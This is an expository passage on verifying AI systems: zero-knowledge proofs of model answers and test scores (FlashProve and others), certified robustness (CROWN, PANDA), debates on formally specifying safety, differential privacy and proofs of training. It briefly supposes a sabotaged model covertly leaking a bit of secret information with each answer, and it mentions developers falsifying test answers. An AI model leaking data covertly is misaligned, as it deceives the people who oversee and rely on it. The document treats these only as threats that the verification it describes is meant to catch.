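An auditor who has a proven answer to every question can mark the answers and add up the score. If the developer wants to keep the answers private too, it can add a proof that, for example, at least 90 of 100 hidden answers match the key. That works for multiple-choice questions. For free-form answers, the auditor has to read them or the developer has to prove that an agreed grading program ran correctly.

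The auditor must insist on a proof for every question, or the developer could leave out the failures. The developer should also publish a single commitment before seeing the questions. Otherwise it could test twenty slightly different versions of the model and certify only the best.

### From small networks to large ones

In 2024, South and colleagues demonstrated verifiable evaluations on a sample of real models, using a proving system meant for any standard neural network. The practical difficulty was that making the proofs takes more computation for larger models. The same year, zkLLM, a system designed for language models, proved a complete inference by a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. The proof was under 200 kilobytes and kept the weights private.

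ZKTorch (2025) returned to the general problem. It breaks a network into standard operations, proves each with a protocol suited to it, and merges the proofs to limit the size of the result. A preprint from the same year, cited in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, reported 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one processor core but did not describe the experiment.

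In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. That August, the start-up Attestable announced that it had made them practical. Its system can handle 16,000 tokens at a time, and its early results show 53 tokens a second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. As noze notes, the company has published nothing that outsiders could use to repeat the measurement.

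### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve and its code on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model with public weights. The public weights make the experiment easy to repeat, and the proofs hide them in the same way they would hide secret weights.

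The developer first prepares a commitment, which takes about 39 minutes and can be used for roughly 16 million requests. A user downloads about 6.5 megabytes once, then a proof of about 19 megabytes for each request. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and doesn't require a GPU or the weights. Yang (2026) reports in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* that each proof involves about 2,000 sumchecks and that its security depends on the hash function BLAKE2. Razzaq (2026) adds in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that Anthropic expects this design to withstand quantum computers.

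The main saving comes from Maverick's mixture-of-experts design. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses one of them for each token. One further expert runs for every token. Maverick therefore uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters on any one token, and FlashProve has to prove only the calculations that took place. A cheating provider could send every token to whichever expert suited it, so FlashProve must also prove that the router chose correctly, which it does without revealing the choices.

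Maverick's weights take up about 232 gigabytes even when compressed, and an H100 chip holds 80, so FlashProve keeps them in the computer's main memory and loads them onto the chip a section at a time. It also proves requests in batches, which spreads the work of checking the weights against the commitment across several requests. A single request takes 58 seconds, while a batch of 24 takes 223 seconds, or about 9.3 seconds each. Each request contains 1,024 tokens, which gives the headline speed of 110 tokens a second. Batches of 64 run slightly faster, but Razzaq reports that they are unreliable on an 80-gigabyte chip.

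The speed counts every token in the request, including the prompt. Sun explains that in the main test, each proof checks only the first output token and shows that the committed model gave it the highest score of any token in the vocabulary. One H100 therefore certifies one such answer every 9.3 seconds. A single token is enough for a multiple-choice test in which the model replies with one letter.

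The team also checked every token of longer replies and found no measurable increase in proving time. This is expected because a language model reading a finished text computes its predictions for every position in a single pass. The system checked about 39 reply tokens a second.

An earlier open-source system, VerInf, had also produced a proof for Maverick. Proving 1,000 tokens took 14.3 hours, and the 93.6-gigabyte proof took another 17.7 hours to verify. Yang reports that FlashProve is a 5,500-fold improvement, which is roughly the ratio of the two proving times. But VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine much less powerful than an H100 server, and the two tests set up the task differently, so some of that gain doesn't come from better cryptography.

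Attestable's figures can be compared with FlashProve's because both come from one H100. Gemma 4 31B uses all its parameters on every token, so 53 tokens a second means about 1,600 billion parameter uses a second. For FlashProve, 17 billion parameters per token at 110 tokens a second gives about 1,900 billion. If Attestable's figures are right, two teams have reached similar speeds with very different models, which makes it less likely that FlashProve's result depends on something peculiar to Maverick.

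According to Anthropic, a proof takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on eight H100s. Sun reports that the comparison is with vLLM's first stage, in which the model reads the whole prompt at once. Writing a reply one token at a time takes much more GPU time per token than reading the prompt, so the ratio should be lower for a long reply.

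### Short texts, whole numbers and no randomness

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, or around 750 English words, including both the prompt and the reply. Many exam-style questions fit within that limit, but it is too short for a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before answering or an agent that spends hours on a software task. Many of the more worrying abilities of current models show up in these longer tasks.

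The published tests also cover only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial services usually pick at random among the more likely tokens to make replies more varied. To certify such a reply, the provider would also have to prove that it drew its random numbers fairly, since a provider who could choose them could steer the reply.

Finally, the proof applies to a whole-number version of Maverick, which the team made from a third party's compressed weights. Services mostly run models with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Such differences occasionally change which token scores highest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes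 that even with greedy decoding, commercial services can give different answers to the same question. Whole-number arithmetic avoids this, but a certificate for the whole-number model doesn't strictly apply to a floating-point one. A developer who wanted the certificate to cover its product would have to serve customers the whole-number version.

### What the computer-checked proofs cover

Claude, Anthropic's model, did much of the work on FlashProve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Yang, Lean files make up about 95% of the published code.

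The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only what the soundness theorem covers. Users would normally run a faster verifier written in C++, which has no such proof but agreed with the slow one on every test.

However, as Pogorelec explains, there are three versions of FlashProve (the written paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs), and the team does not promise that they match. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they express the right claims. Nobody has formally verified the prover either. A bug there would do little harm to soundness, because the verifier would reject invalid proofs. The greater risk is to the developer's secrecy, because a prover that failed to mask a number would still produce proofs that pass, and each one might leak something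 about the weights.

### What a 10,000-question test would cost

Suppose an auditor sets 10,000 multiple-choice questions, each taking up one full request. At FlashProve's published speeds, the costs would be:

| | Per question | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Proving, on one H100 | 9.3 seconds | about 26 hours |
| Size of the proofs | 18.78 MB | about 188 GB |
| Verifying, one proof at a time | 17 seconds | about 47 hours |

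If an H100 rents for $4 an hour, the proving costs just over $100. At VerInf's published speed, the same test would have taken its machine about 16 years and produced about 936 terabytes of proofs.

Verification could take about 2.4 hours instead of 47 if the auditor's machine had enough memory to check 24 proofs at once, one per thread. Checking one proof takes 17 seconds on 24 threads and 21 seconds on a single thread, so the extra threads save little time when they all work on the same proof.

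Running the test without proofs would take about 20 minutes of GPU time. The 26 hours of proving are needed only because the weights are secret, since an auditor who had them would do better to repeat the test than to check the certificate.

The auditor could also ask for fewer proofs. The developer would publish all 10,000 answers, and the auditor would then pick 500 at random for the developer to prove, which would take about 1.3 GPU-hours. If the developer had falsified 100 answers to raise the score by one percentage point, the sample would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. But a developer who falsified only ten answers would escape detection about 60% of the time.

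Sampling matters even more for checking that customers get the certified model. Proving every reply would take dozens of times as many chips as generating the replies. But if the provider had to prove one randomly chosen request in a thousand, it would need at most 10% more chips. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of a million requests, the chance that all thousand checks would miss those requests is about 1 in 23,000. The provider must not know in advance which replies it will have to prove. This is easy to arrange because FlashProve makes its proofs after the user has received the reply, but it also means that users may act on a tampered reply before the proof fails.

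Some people who work on verification are still cautious about zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which proposes a way for rivals to check how each other's AI chips are being used, also relies on random samples from records that the operator has already committed to. Its first choice is to re-run the sampled calculations on isolated machines, and its second is to use zero-knowledge proofs, "if and when they mature". That order still seems right for long conversations and agents, even after FlashProve. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", and Syzov (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it. For tests made up of short questions, the compute required is no longer a good objection. Even at 10,000 tokens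 per question, the test would take about 250 GPU-hours, a small amount for a large developer, if FlashProve could handle that length and the compute rose only in proportion.

### What the proofs give away

A FlashProve proof hides the weights, the intermediate values and the router's choices, but not the architecture. The verifier has to know which calculations to check, so the developer must disclose how many layers the model has, how large its matrices are and how they connect. Leading developers often keep these details secret too, partly because they indicate what a model costs to run. A developer could hide some of them by padding the model to a standard size, but would also have to prove the calculations this adds.

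The verifier also needs the whole input, which for a commercial product includes any hidden instructions the provider puts before the user's message. The provider would have to reveal those instructions or extend the proof to cover a commitment to them. Proofs about the model don't cover the rest of the product, such as a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals the claim it proves, and that claim can be informative. If a certificate showed that a model scored 95% on a test of dangerous biology, thieves would know that its weights were worth stealing. If the developer publishes the model's answers along with the score, competitors can train their own models to imitate those answers, just as they can with answers they buy. Proofs tied to a public commitment would also show customers exactly when the provider changed the model, which some providers might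 prefer not to announce.

The auditor also loses some secrecy, because the developer has to run the model on the auditor's questions to prove the model's answers. The commitment stops the developer from changing the model being tested, but the developer can train its next model on the same questions, so the auditor will need new ones.

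## Proofs that cover every input, and whether safety can be stated precisely enough

A certified test score covers only the questions on the test, whereas a winning strategy must answer every move the opponent might make. A proof that a model has some property for every input in a region is closer to such a strategy. Researchers have produced proofs of this kind for small networks for some years, and *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) showed how to do so without revealing the weights.

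Proofs of this sort need an exact statement of the property being proved. The property Zhong and colleagues chose is easy to state exactly, but people have long disagreed about whether the properties meant by "safety" can be stated that way.

### Robustness around one input

The property is local robustness, which means small changes to an input never change the model's answer. For example, if a hospital uses a model to predict a patient's risk level from a description of symptoms, a typo or a synonym should not change the prediction from high risk to low.

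A classifier turns an input x, which is a list of numbers, into a score for each possible label and answers with the label that scores highest. Write f_c(x) for the score of label c, and suppose that c is the answer for a particular input x₀. The classifier is locally robust at x₀, with radius ε, if

f_t(x) ≤ f_c(x)

for every other label t and every input x in which no number differs from its counterpart in x₀ by more than ε.

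Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could only rise by ε, fall by ε or stay the same, the region around one image would contain 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴. Nobody can test them all, and an attacker needs only one that changes the classifier's answer.

A robust answer can still be wrong. If a classifier mistakes an image of a 4 for a 9, a proof of robustness at that image shows only that the classifier makes the same mistake on all similar images.

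### Bounding a network with straight lines

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a method that proves local robustness without testing inputs one by one. It gave useful guarantees for networks with more than 10,000 neurons.

In these networks, each layer applies a simple non-linear function to weighted sums of the numbers it receives. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Weighted sums are easy to bound, so CROWN encloses each non-linear function between two straight lines.

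Take the tiny network f(x) = 2 − ReLU(x), with x anywhere between −1 and 1. On that range, the line 0.5x + 0.5 is never below ReLU(x), since the two meet at both ends and the line is higher in between. Therefore

f(x) ≥ 2 − (0.5x + 0.5) = 1.5 − 0.5x.

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 1, where it equals 1. So f(x) ≥ 1 for every x in the range, although we only had to check one value of x. Here the bound is also exact, because f(1) = 1.

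In a full network, the aim is to show that f_t(x) − f_c(x) is never above 0. This difference is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. CROWN replaces each output with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative, since multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. The result is a weighted sum of the numbers entering that layer, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. CROWN repeats the replacement, layer by layer, until it has a bound that depends only on the pixels. This bound is largest when every pixel with a positive coefficient goes up by ε and every other pixel goes down by ε. If that largest value is not above 0, label t cannot beat label c anywhere in the region.

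The lines depend on the range of numbers each neuron can receive, so CROWN first has to run the same procedure for each earlier layer, starting with the first.

### Why a true claim can fail

Suppose two neurons both receive x, and the network subtracts one output from the other. The result, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), is always 0. For x between −1 and 1, CROWN bounds the first neuron from below by either 0 or x, and the second from above by 0.5x + 0.5. If it uses 0, the lower bound on the difference is −0.5x − 0.5, which falls to −1 at x = 1. If it uses x, the lower bound is 0.5x − 0.5, which falls to −1 at x = −1. Either way, CROWN can prove only that the difference is at least −1.

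The lines leave out the fact that both neurons receive the same number. A later version, α-CROWN, allows the lower line any slope from 0 to 1. A slope of one half improves the bound to −0.5, which is still below 0. In a deep network, this slack tends to build up from layer to layer.

Splitting a ReLU's input range at 0 removes the approximation error, because ReLU is a straight line on each half. But a network with n neurons may require checking up to 2ⁿ combinations of halves. Exact verification of local robustness is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, so CROWN is fast only because it fails to prove some true claims.

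When CROWN fails to certify a case, either a small change to the input can flip the model's answer, or the model is robust and CROWN could not prove it. Its output does not show which. Zhong and colleagues ran CROWN on 100 cases for each of several networks. It certified at least 93 for every digit classifier, but only 54 for a classifier of medical queries and 3 for one that detects text written by robots.

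### PANDA

Zhong and colleagues' system, PANDA, combines CROWN with the sort of proofs that certify individual answers. Proving every step of CROWN would be expensive, particularly for curved functions, where choosing good lines involves an iterative search. PANDA avoids this by leaving the search out of the proof:

1. The developer and the verifier agree on the input, the radius, the claim and the network's architecture.
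2. The developer runs a whole-number version of CROWN privately and keeps all the lines, ranges and intermediate bounds.
3. The developer commits to these numbers and to the weights.
4. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the lines are valid, that the bounds follow from them and the weights, and that the final bound implies the claim.

The verifier does not need to know how the developer found the lines, because a valid but poorly chosen line can only weaken the final bound.

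For ReLU, it is easy to prove that the lines are valid. The upper line has to meet ReLU at both ends of the neuron's range, and the lower line has to pass through zero with a slope of 0 or 1.

S-shaped functions, such as the sigmoid, are harder. The upper line must stay above the curve at infinitely many points, and checking only a sample could miss a point where it doesn't. But the distance between a line and a smooth curve can be smallest only at the ends of the range or where the two have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has at most two points with any given slope, so it is enough to check those and the two ends, at most four points in all.

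A complication is that the points of equal slope may lie outside the neuron's range, where it doesn't matter whether the line is above the curve. If the developer revealed whether a point was inside, it would leak a little about the weights. For the right-hand point z, the team therefore uses a single inequality,

(u − z)(h(z) − σ(z)) ≥ 0,

where u is the upper end of the range, h is the line and σ is the curve. If z is inside the range, the first factor is positive and the line has to be above the curve. If z is beyond u, the first factor is negative, and the lines CROWN chooses turn out to make the second factor negative or zero as well. The verifier learns only that the inequality holds.

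The largest networks in the tests had 2.9 million parameters and classified handwritten digits. With ReLU, proving took just under 4 minutes on one processor core and verification took just under 10 seconds. With S-shaped functions, they took about 5½ minutes and 14 seconds. CROWN alone took less than half a second, so hiding the weights made the developer's computation roughly 500 times longer in the ReLU case.

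The earlier system FairProof could handle only about 100 parameters, because it enumerates the combinations of halves that CROWN avoids. Zhong and colleagues tried it on their smallest digit classifier, which has about 16,000 parameters. After 32 minutes of preparation, four of the five proofs were unfinished after an hour, and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 gigabytes. PANDA needed 23 seconds for each proof on the same network. (FairProof's developers never released the code for the preparation stage, so the team had to write its own version.)

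PANDA is not yet ready to protect a real model. For simplicity, the published code uses versions of the cryptographic components that don't hide anything. The team estimates that the hiding versions would multiply the proving time by a small constant.

Rounding is a more serious problem. CROWN's guarantees assume exact arithmetic, and the team has not proved that the whole-number version preserves them, even for a whole-number network. Its evidence is experimental. PANDA's bounds were within about 6% of CROWN's on the large networks, and PANDA certified every claim it was tested on. But CROWN had already certified all of those claims, so the experiment could not have caught PANDA certifying a claim that CROWN would reject. A rival system called Azkaban accounts for rounding rigorously, but its proofs are much larger and take longer to produce.

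*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) presents SecureCROWN, another way to run CROWN privately. The model's owner and the input's owner compute the bounds jointly, and neither sees the other's data. However, SecureCROWN's guarantees assume that both follow the protocol, which is a strong assumption about a developer under audit. Unlike PANDA, SecureCROWN also gives outsiders no way to check the result.

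### The distance to a language model

Llama 4 Maverick, the model in Anthropic's FlashProve tests, has about 138,000 times as many parameters as PANDA's largest network. The running time of CROWN and PANDA grows at most with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. For a plain network with 100 layers of 16,384 neurons, or about 27 billion parameters, scaling up the ReLU result at that rate gives a running time of around 18 years on one core. Thousands of cores could cut that to days, so a lack of computing power alone might not rule out a proof for a network of this size.

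The slack in the bounds is probably a worse obstacle, since it can build up far more over a hundred layers than over four. PANDA handles only plain feed-forward networks, but language models also contain attention layers, which multiply computed values by one another.

A "small change" is also harder to define for text than for images. Brightening a pixel slightly gives another image, but slightly changing the numbers that encode a sentence usually gives numbers that correspond to no sentence. A paraphrase with the same meaning may also be encoded by very different numbers. The proof covers a region that is easy to describe in numbers, and someone has to judge how well that region matches the rewordings that matter.

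Finally, each proof covers only the inputs close to a single input, so a developer could prove robustness around a million inputs and still have proved nothing about the inputs outside those regions.

### Safety and the world outside the model

Local robustness compares a model's answers with one another, so one can define it without mentioning anything outside the model. Harm, however, depends on facts outside the model, since the same advice about a drug can save one patient and kill another.

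*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to deal with this by modelling the outside world mathematically. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to.

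They argue that testing cannot give enough assurance for powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. They use bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while today fewer than 0.4% collapse per decade. On their 0-to-10 scale of verification methods, a standard set of tests is at level 2 and strong guarantees start at level 8. A zero-knowledge proof of a test score makes the score trustworthy, but the evidence is still at level 2.

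Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that some specifications are hard to write. Formalising "the chatbot never gives harmful advice" would require a very detailed world model, and people would still disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but then one needs a reliable way to read its beliefs.

They suggest several ways around the problem. A specification can be stricter than necessary, for example by forbidding a system from affecting anything outside a fixed area. It can also apply to a whole product when its parts are hard to specify. "The car does not hit anything" is much easier to express than a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which nobody can write. Some useful specifications are already simple. Following the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, they mention computers that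 nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the world. NASA's engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. It guaranteed that certain internal bugs would not make the program fail, but not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect verification would have left the other four fifths.

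He thinks the gap is much larger for the threats people worry about most. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, which was about the limit of what was possible. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, all of them more complicated. For misinformation, it isn't clear what to simulate, since a true photograph can mislead people when posted out of context. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he compares the request to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

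A reader's reply to Dickson's post points out that Dalrymple and colleagues had asked for something narrower, a synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. This is easy to specify because it needs only a list of forbidden sequences. The correction is fair, but the narrower property is also weaker. Someone could still use such machines to help make a weapon, without invalidating the proof, by altering a listed virus slightly or by ordering harmless-looking fragments from several machines and joining them later.

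Dickson also objects that a chatbot user cannot know whether a proof describes the system they are talking to. Since FlashProve, this objection is much weaker for the model itself, because a developer can now tie the model's short answers to the same commitment as proofs about it. The objection still applies to physical machines, which somebody has to inspect.

Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He wants to start with the infrastructure that a hostile AI might attack, by proving that software has no security holes and that hardware doesn't leak its keys. He also expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, so that such proofs would take little effort.

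Another commenter accepted much of this but pointed out that it is much easier to prove that a system can withstand attack than to prove that it is no threat to anything else. I think this distinction is decisive for general-purpose AI. One can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because the program's own code determines that. Proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in some old database server elsewhere on the internet would require a specification that describes every other system the program might affect, including flaws that nobody has discovered.

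AI systems have since become good enough at formal proof that theorem-proving is no longer the main constraint. Dickson had expected them to help with theorem-proving but doubted that they would help much with world models and specifications, where most of the remaining difficulty lies.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. Their first reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most q, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. This bound can be weak. With q at one in a thousand, it is only 37% over 1,000 steps. To reach 99%, q would have to be about one in 100,000, and someone would have to justify that figure.

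They also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Like Nash's argument about Hex, this supports the existence of something without showing how to find it. The AI's predictions might be encoded in billions of weights in a form that nobody can read or check.

### Narrower claims since 2024

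Some supporters have since lowered their aims. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, and others accept that a foolproof specification might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours, which is not feasible. They propose a guardrail that blocks an action if the probability of harm is too high under any plausible interpretation of the specification. With a limit of 1%, for example, it would block an action that has a 0.1% probability of harm under one reading of "harm" and 3% under another. This copes with vague wording, but the protection depends on how accurate the probability estimates are.

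The British research funder ARIA has also redirected Safeguarded AI, the programme Dalrymple set up to pursue these ideas. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the programme will build general tools for mathematical assurance instead of concentrating on controlling physical systems. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann makes cybersecurity the initial focus and says that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely.

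ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so it is not admitting that Dickson was right. But exact specifications are unusually easy to find in cybersecurity. The field also has a good precedent in seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

Ammann observes that as AI takes over the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must be able to audit. This suits secret models fairly well, because outsiders can examine a specification and a world model without seeing the weights. Ammann names zero-knowledge proofs as one way to keep the rest private.

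The history of cryptography may be the best reason for optimism that safety can be defined precisely. "Reveals nothing" once sounded as vague as "does no harm", until Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff gave it a definition that could be used in proofs. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, hopes to do the same for AI safety, and its founders include researchers who have made vague concepts precise in cryptography. But secrecy depends on what someone can compute from a set of messages, which is already a mathematical question, while harm depends on bodies, institutions and opinions about what counts as harm.

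A specification also doesn't have to cover everything people value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system. A firewall's specification can safely omit medicine, but an assistant that gives medical advice, writes software and spends money needs a much more complete one.

### Which properties one can state

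The examples so far fall into three groups:

| Property wanted | Can one state it? | Statement or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A program never runs two motors in opposite directions | Exactly | A condition on the program's outputs |
| A synthesiser never makes a listed DNA sequence | Exactly | A comparison with the list |
| A model never produces a certain string | Exactly | A condition on every prompt up to a fixed length |
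| Rewording a symptom never changes a patient's risk level | Through a proxy | No change of up to ε in the encoded text alters the answer |
| A lender's model ignores an applicant's sex | Through a proxy | Changing only that entry never alters the decision |
| A model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon | Through a proxy | A low score on a chosen set of questions |
| A chatbot never misinforms anyone | Not yet | Depends on context and on what readers come to believe |
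| A program never harms another system | Not yet | Requires a description of all the other systems |
| A chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful | Not yet | Requires a reliable way to read its beliefs |

Some exact statements are impossible to prove in practice, such as that a large language model will never produce a forbidden string. An exact statement may also be too narrow to be very useful, since a model that never produces the string can still express the same idea in other words.

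The danger of a proxy is that the developer trains the model to satisfy only the proxy. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. A lender's model could pass the test in the table and still treat women differently by inferring an applicant's sex from a first name or shopping history.

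## Proving how a model was made instead of inspecting its weights

Nash proved from the rules of Hex alone that the first player can force a win. Similar arguments exist for AI, some of them very short. They start from how a system is built and reach a conclusion about every system built that way, so nobody needs to look at the weights.

### A program around the model

Suppose a health insurer uses a model to handle requests for treatment, and customers only ever see the output of this public program:

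1. Run the model on the request, for at most one minute.
2. If the model's reply is exactly the word "approve", print "approve".
3. Otherwise, print "refer to a doctor".

This program never rejects a request, whether the model is good, broken or sabotaged, because no line of it prints a rejection. Without the time limit, a model could in effect reject a request by never finishing.

The proof is easy because the property it establishes is so weak. A model that approves everything has this property, and so does one that approves every man and refers every woman to a doctor. A sabotaged model could also have it while leaking one bit of secret information with each answer. A chatbot cannot have a similar guarantee against harmful advice, because its wrapper has to let almost any text through.

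### Differential privacy

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, including personal details. Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure that limits how much any one example can affect the resulting model. A procedure T, which makes some random choices, has this property if

Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible models and every pair of datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single example. Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy.

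*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) describes a Google language model with a billion parameters and a guarantee of this kind. The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where an example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, including a sequence can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the allowance δ. If a model trained without a patient's record has a one in a million chance of printing the patient's phone number, training on the record can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million.

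In ordinary training, each step computes how the weights should change to better fit each example in a batch (the example's gradient) and moves the weights by the average. The private version shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed limit, then adds random noise to the total. In VaultGemma's case, the noise was typically about 0.6 times the limit, so one sequence could still stand out in a batch known to contain it. But each of the 100,000 batches was a random selection of about 518,000 sequences from a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, so a given sequence had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any particular batch. The proof adds up what each step could reveal, without referring to the finished weights.

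The team also gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training excerpts and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, but did detect some in every Gemma model they compared it with, all of which Google had trained without differential privacy. The theorem covers every sequence and every extraction method, while this test tried only one method on those excerpts.

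However, the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate examples, and the team's sampling could include a document up to seven times. By a standard result, the factor for seven copies is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is hardly any protection. Protection also weakens for a phone number that appears on many web pages.

### Why an outsider needs proof of the procedure

Google published VaultGemma's weights, but nobody can confirm the privacy guarantee by examining them, because the same weights could have come from a training run with added noise or, by chance, from one without it. Memorised text would be a reason for suspicion, but finding none would not prove that noise was added. Outsiders have to trust Google's account of the training.

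A zero-knowledge proof of training could replace that trust. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) define it as a proof that the committed model is the output of a public training algorithm run on a committed dataset. Without such a proof, they point out, a provider could write the model by hand, mix in unauthorised data or skip part of the training.

For differential privacy, the proof must also show that the noise was generated randomly, since a developer who could choose the noise could set it to zero. In one solution, the developer commits to a secret random seed, the auditor then supplies another, and the training uses a combination of the two.

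Melissaris and colleagues built their system for XGBoost, a popular method that makes predictions with a series of decision trees. Their proof checks that each split in the finished trees was the best available for the committed data, without repeating the training, and it can check many trees at once. This shortcut doesn't work for neural networks, because the final weights don't show how training reached them.

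A proof of inference covers one forward pass through the network. A proof of a training step must also cover the weight update and the backward pass, which computes the gradients and needs about two matrix products for every one in the forward pass. An inference system commits to the weights once and uses that commitment for millions of requests, but in training the commitment is out of date after a single step. A large training run has many thousands of steps, each with a huge batch.

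*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. It proves each update of a network with 10 million parameters in under a second, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Kaizen, from 2024, by contrast, needs about 15 minutes per step for a network of similar size. A system that certifies differentially private training took about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 parameters, and VaultGemma has roughly 24,000 times as many.

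For larger models, researchers have been able to prove only fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so the commitment to the frozen weights stays valid from step to step. Their system handles models with up to 13 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that it takes two to four minutes to prove a step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. On longer inputs, proving one step of the 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds. At that rate, one chip would need about 38 days to prove 10,000 steps.

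*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs that a model was trained from a public starting point under a declared training program, and that the training respected quotas on its data sources. Xia and colleagues note that the system can combine the proofs of individual steps into a single certificate for the whole run.

Most of these systems hide the weights and the data but reveal the training method, because the verifier needs to know which procedure to check. Developers often guard that method as closely as the weights.

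### zkLLMPoT

The name of a system published in October 2026 stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training" for large language models, but it does not prove how anyone trained the model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, leave out the backward pass and the updates altogether. The procedure is:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next token, and a range of acceptable values.
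2. The developer commits to the finished weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences.
4. The developer proves the value that the committed model achieves on them.

The system can prove that a model predicts the auditor's text better than an earlier committed version, or that it reaches a declared standard on a specialised task. It can also prove the gap in the model's performance between two groups of people, the model's score on a set of refusals, or how easily the model predicts a particular passage. Unusually easy prediction suggests memorisation. Each proof also shows that the evaluation used the declared architecture and measure.

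All of these claims are about results, so a model with a good enough score would pass even if it had been trained on stolen data or its developer had skipped the promised privacy noise. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance.

The zkLLMPoT paper reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, with a test sequence of 512 tokens. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial numbers, not measurements of a complete proof for a real model. The paper's comparison with Kaizen and other proofs of training is misleading, because those systems prove a much harder claim. zkLLMPoT is fast because it runs the model once, however long the training took.

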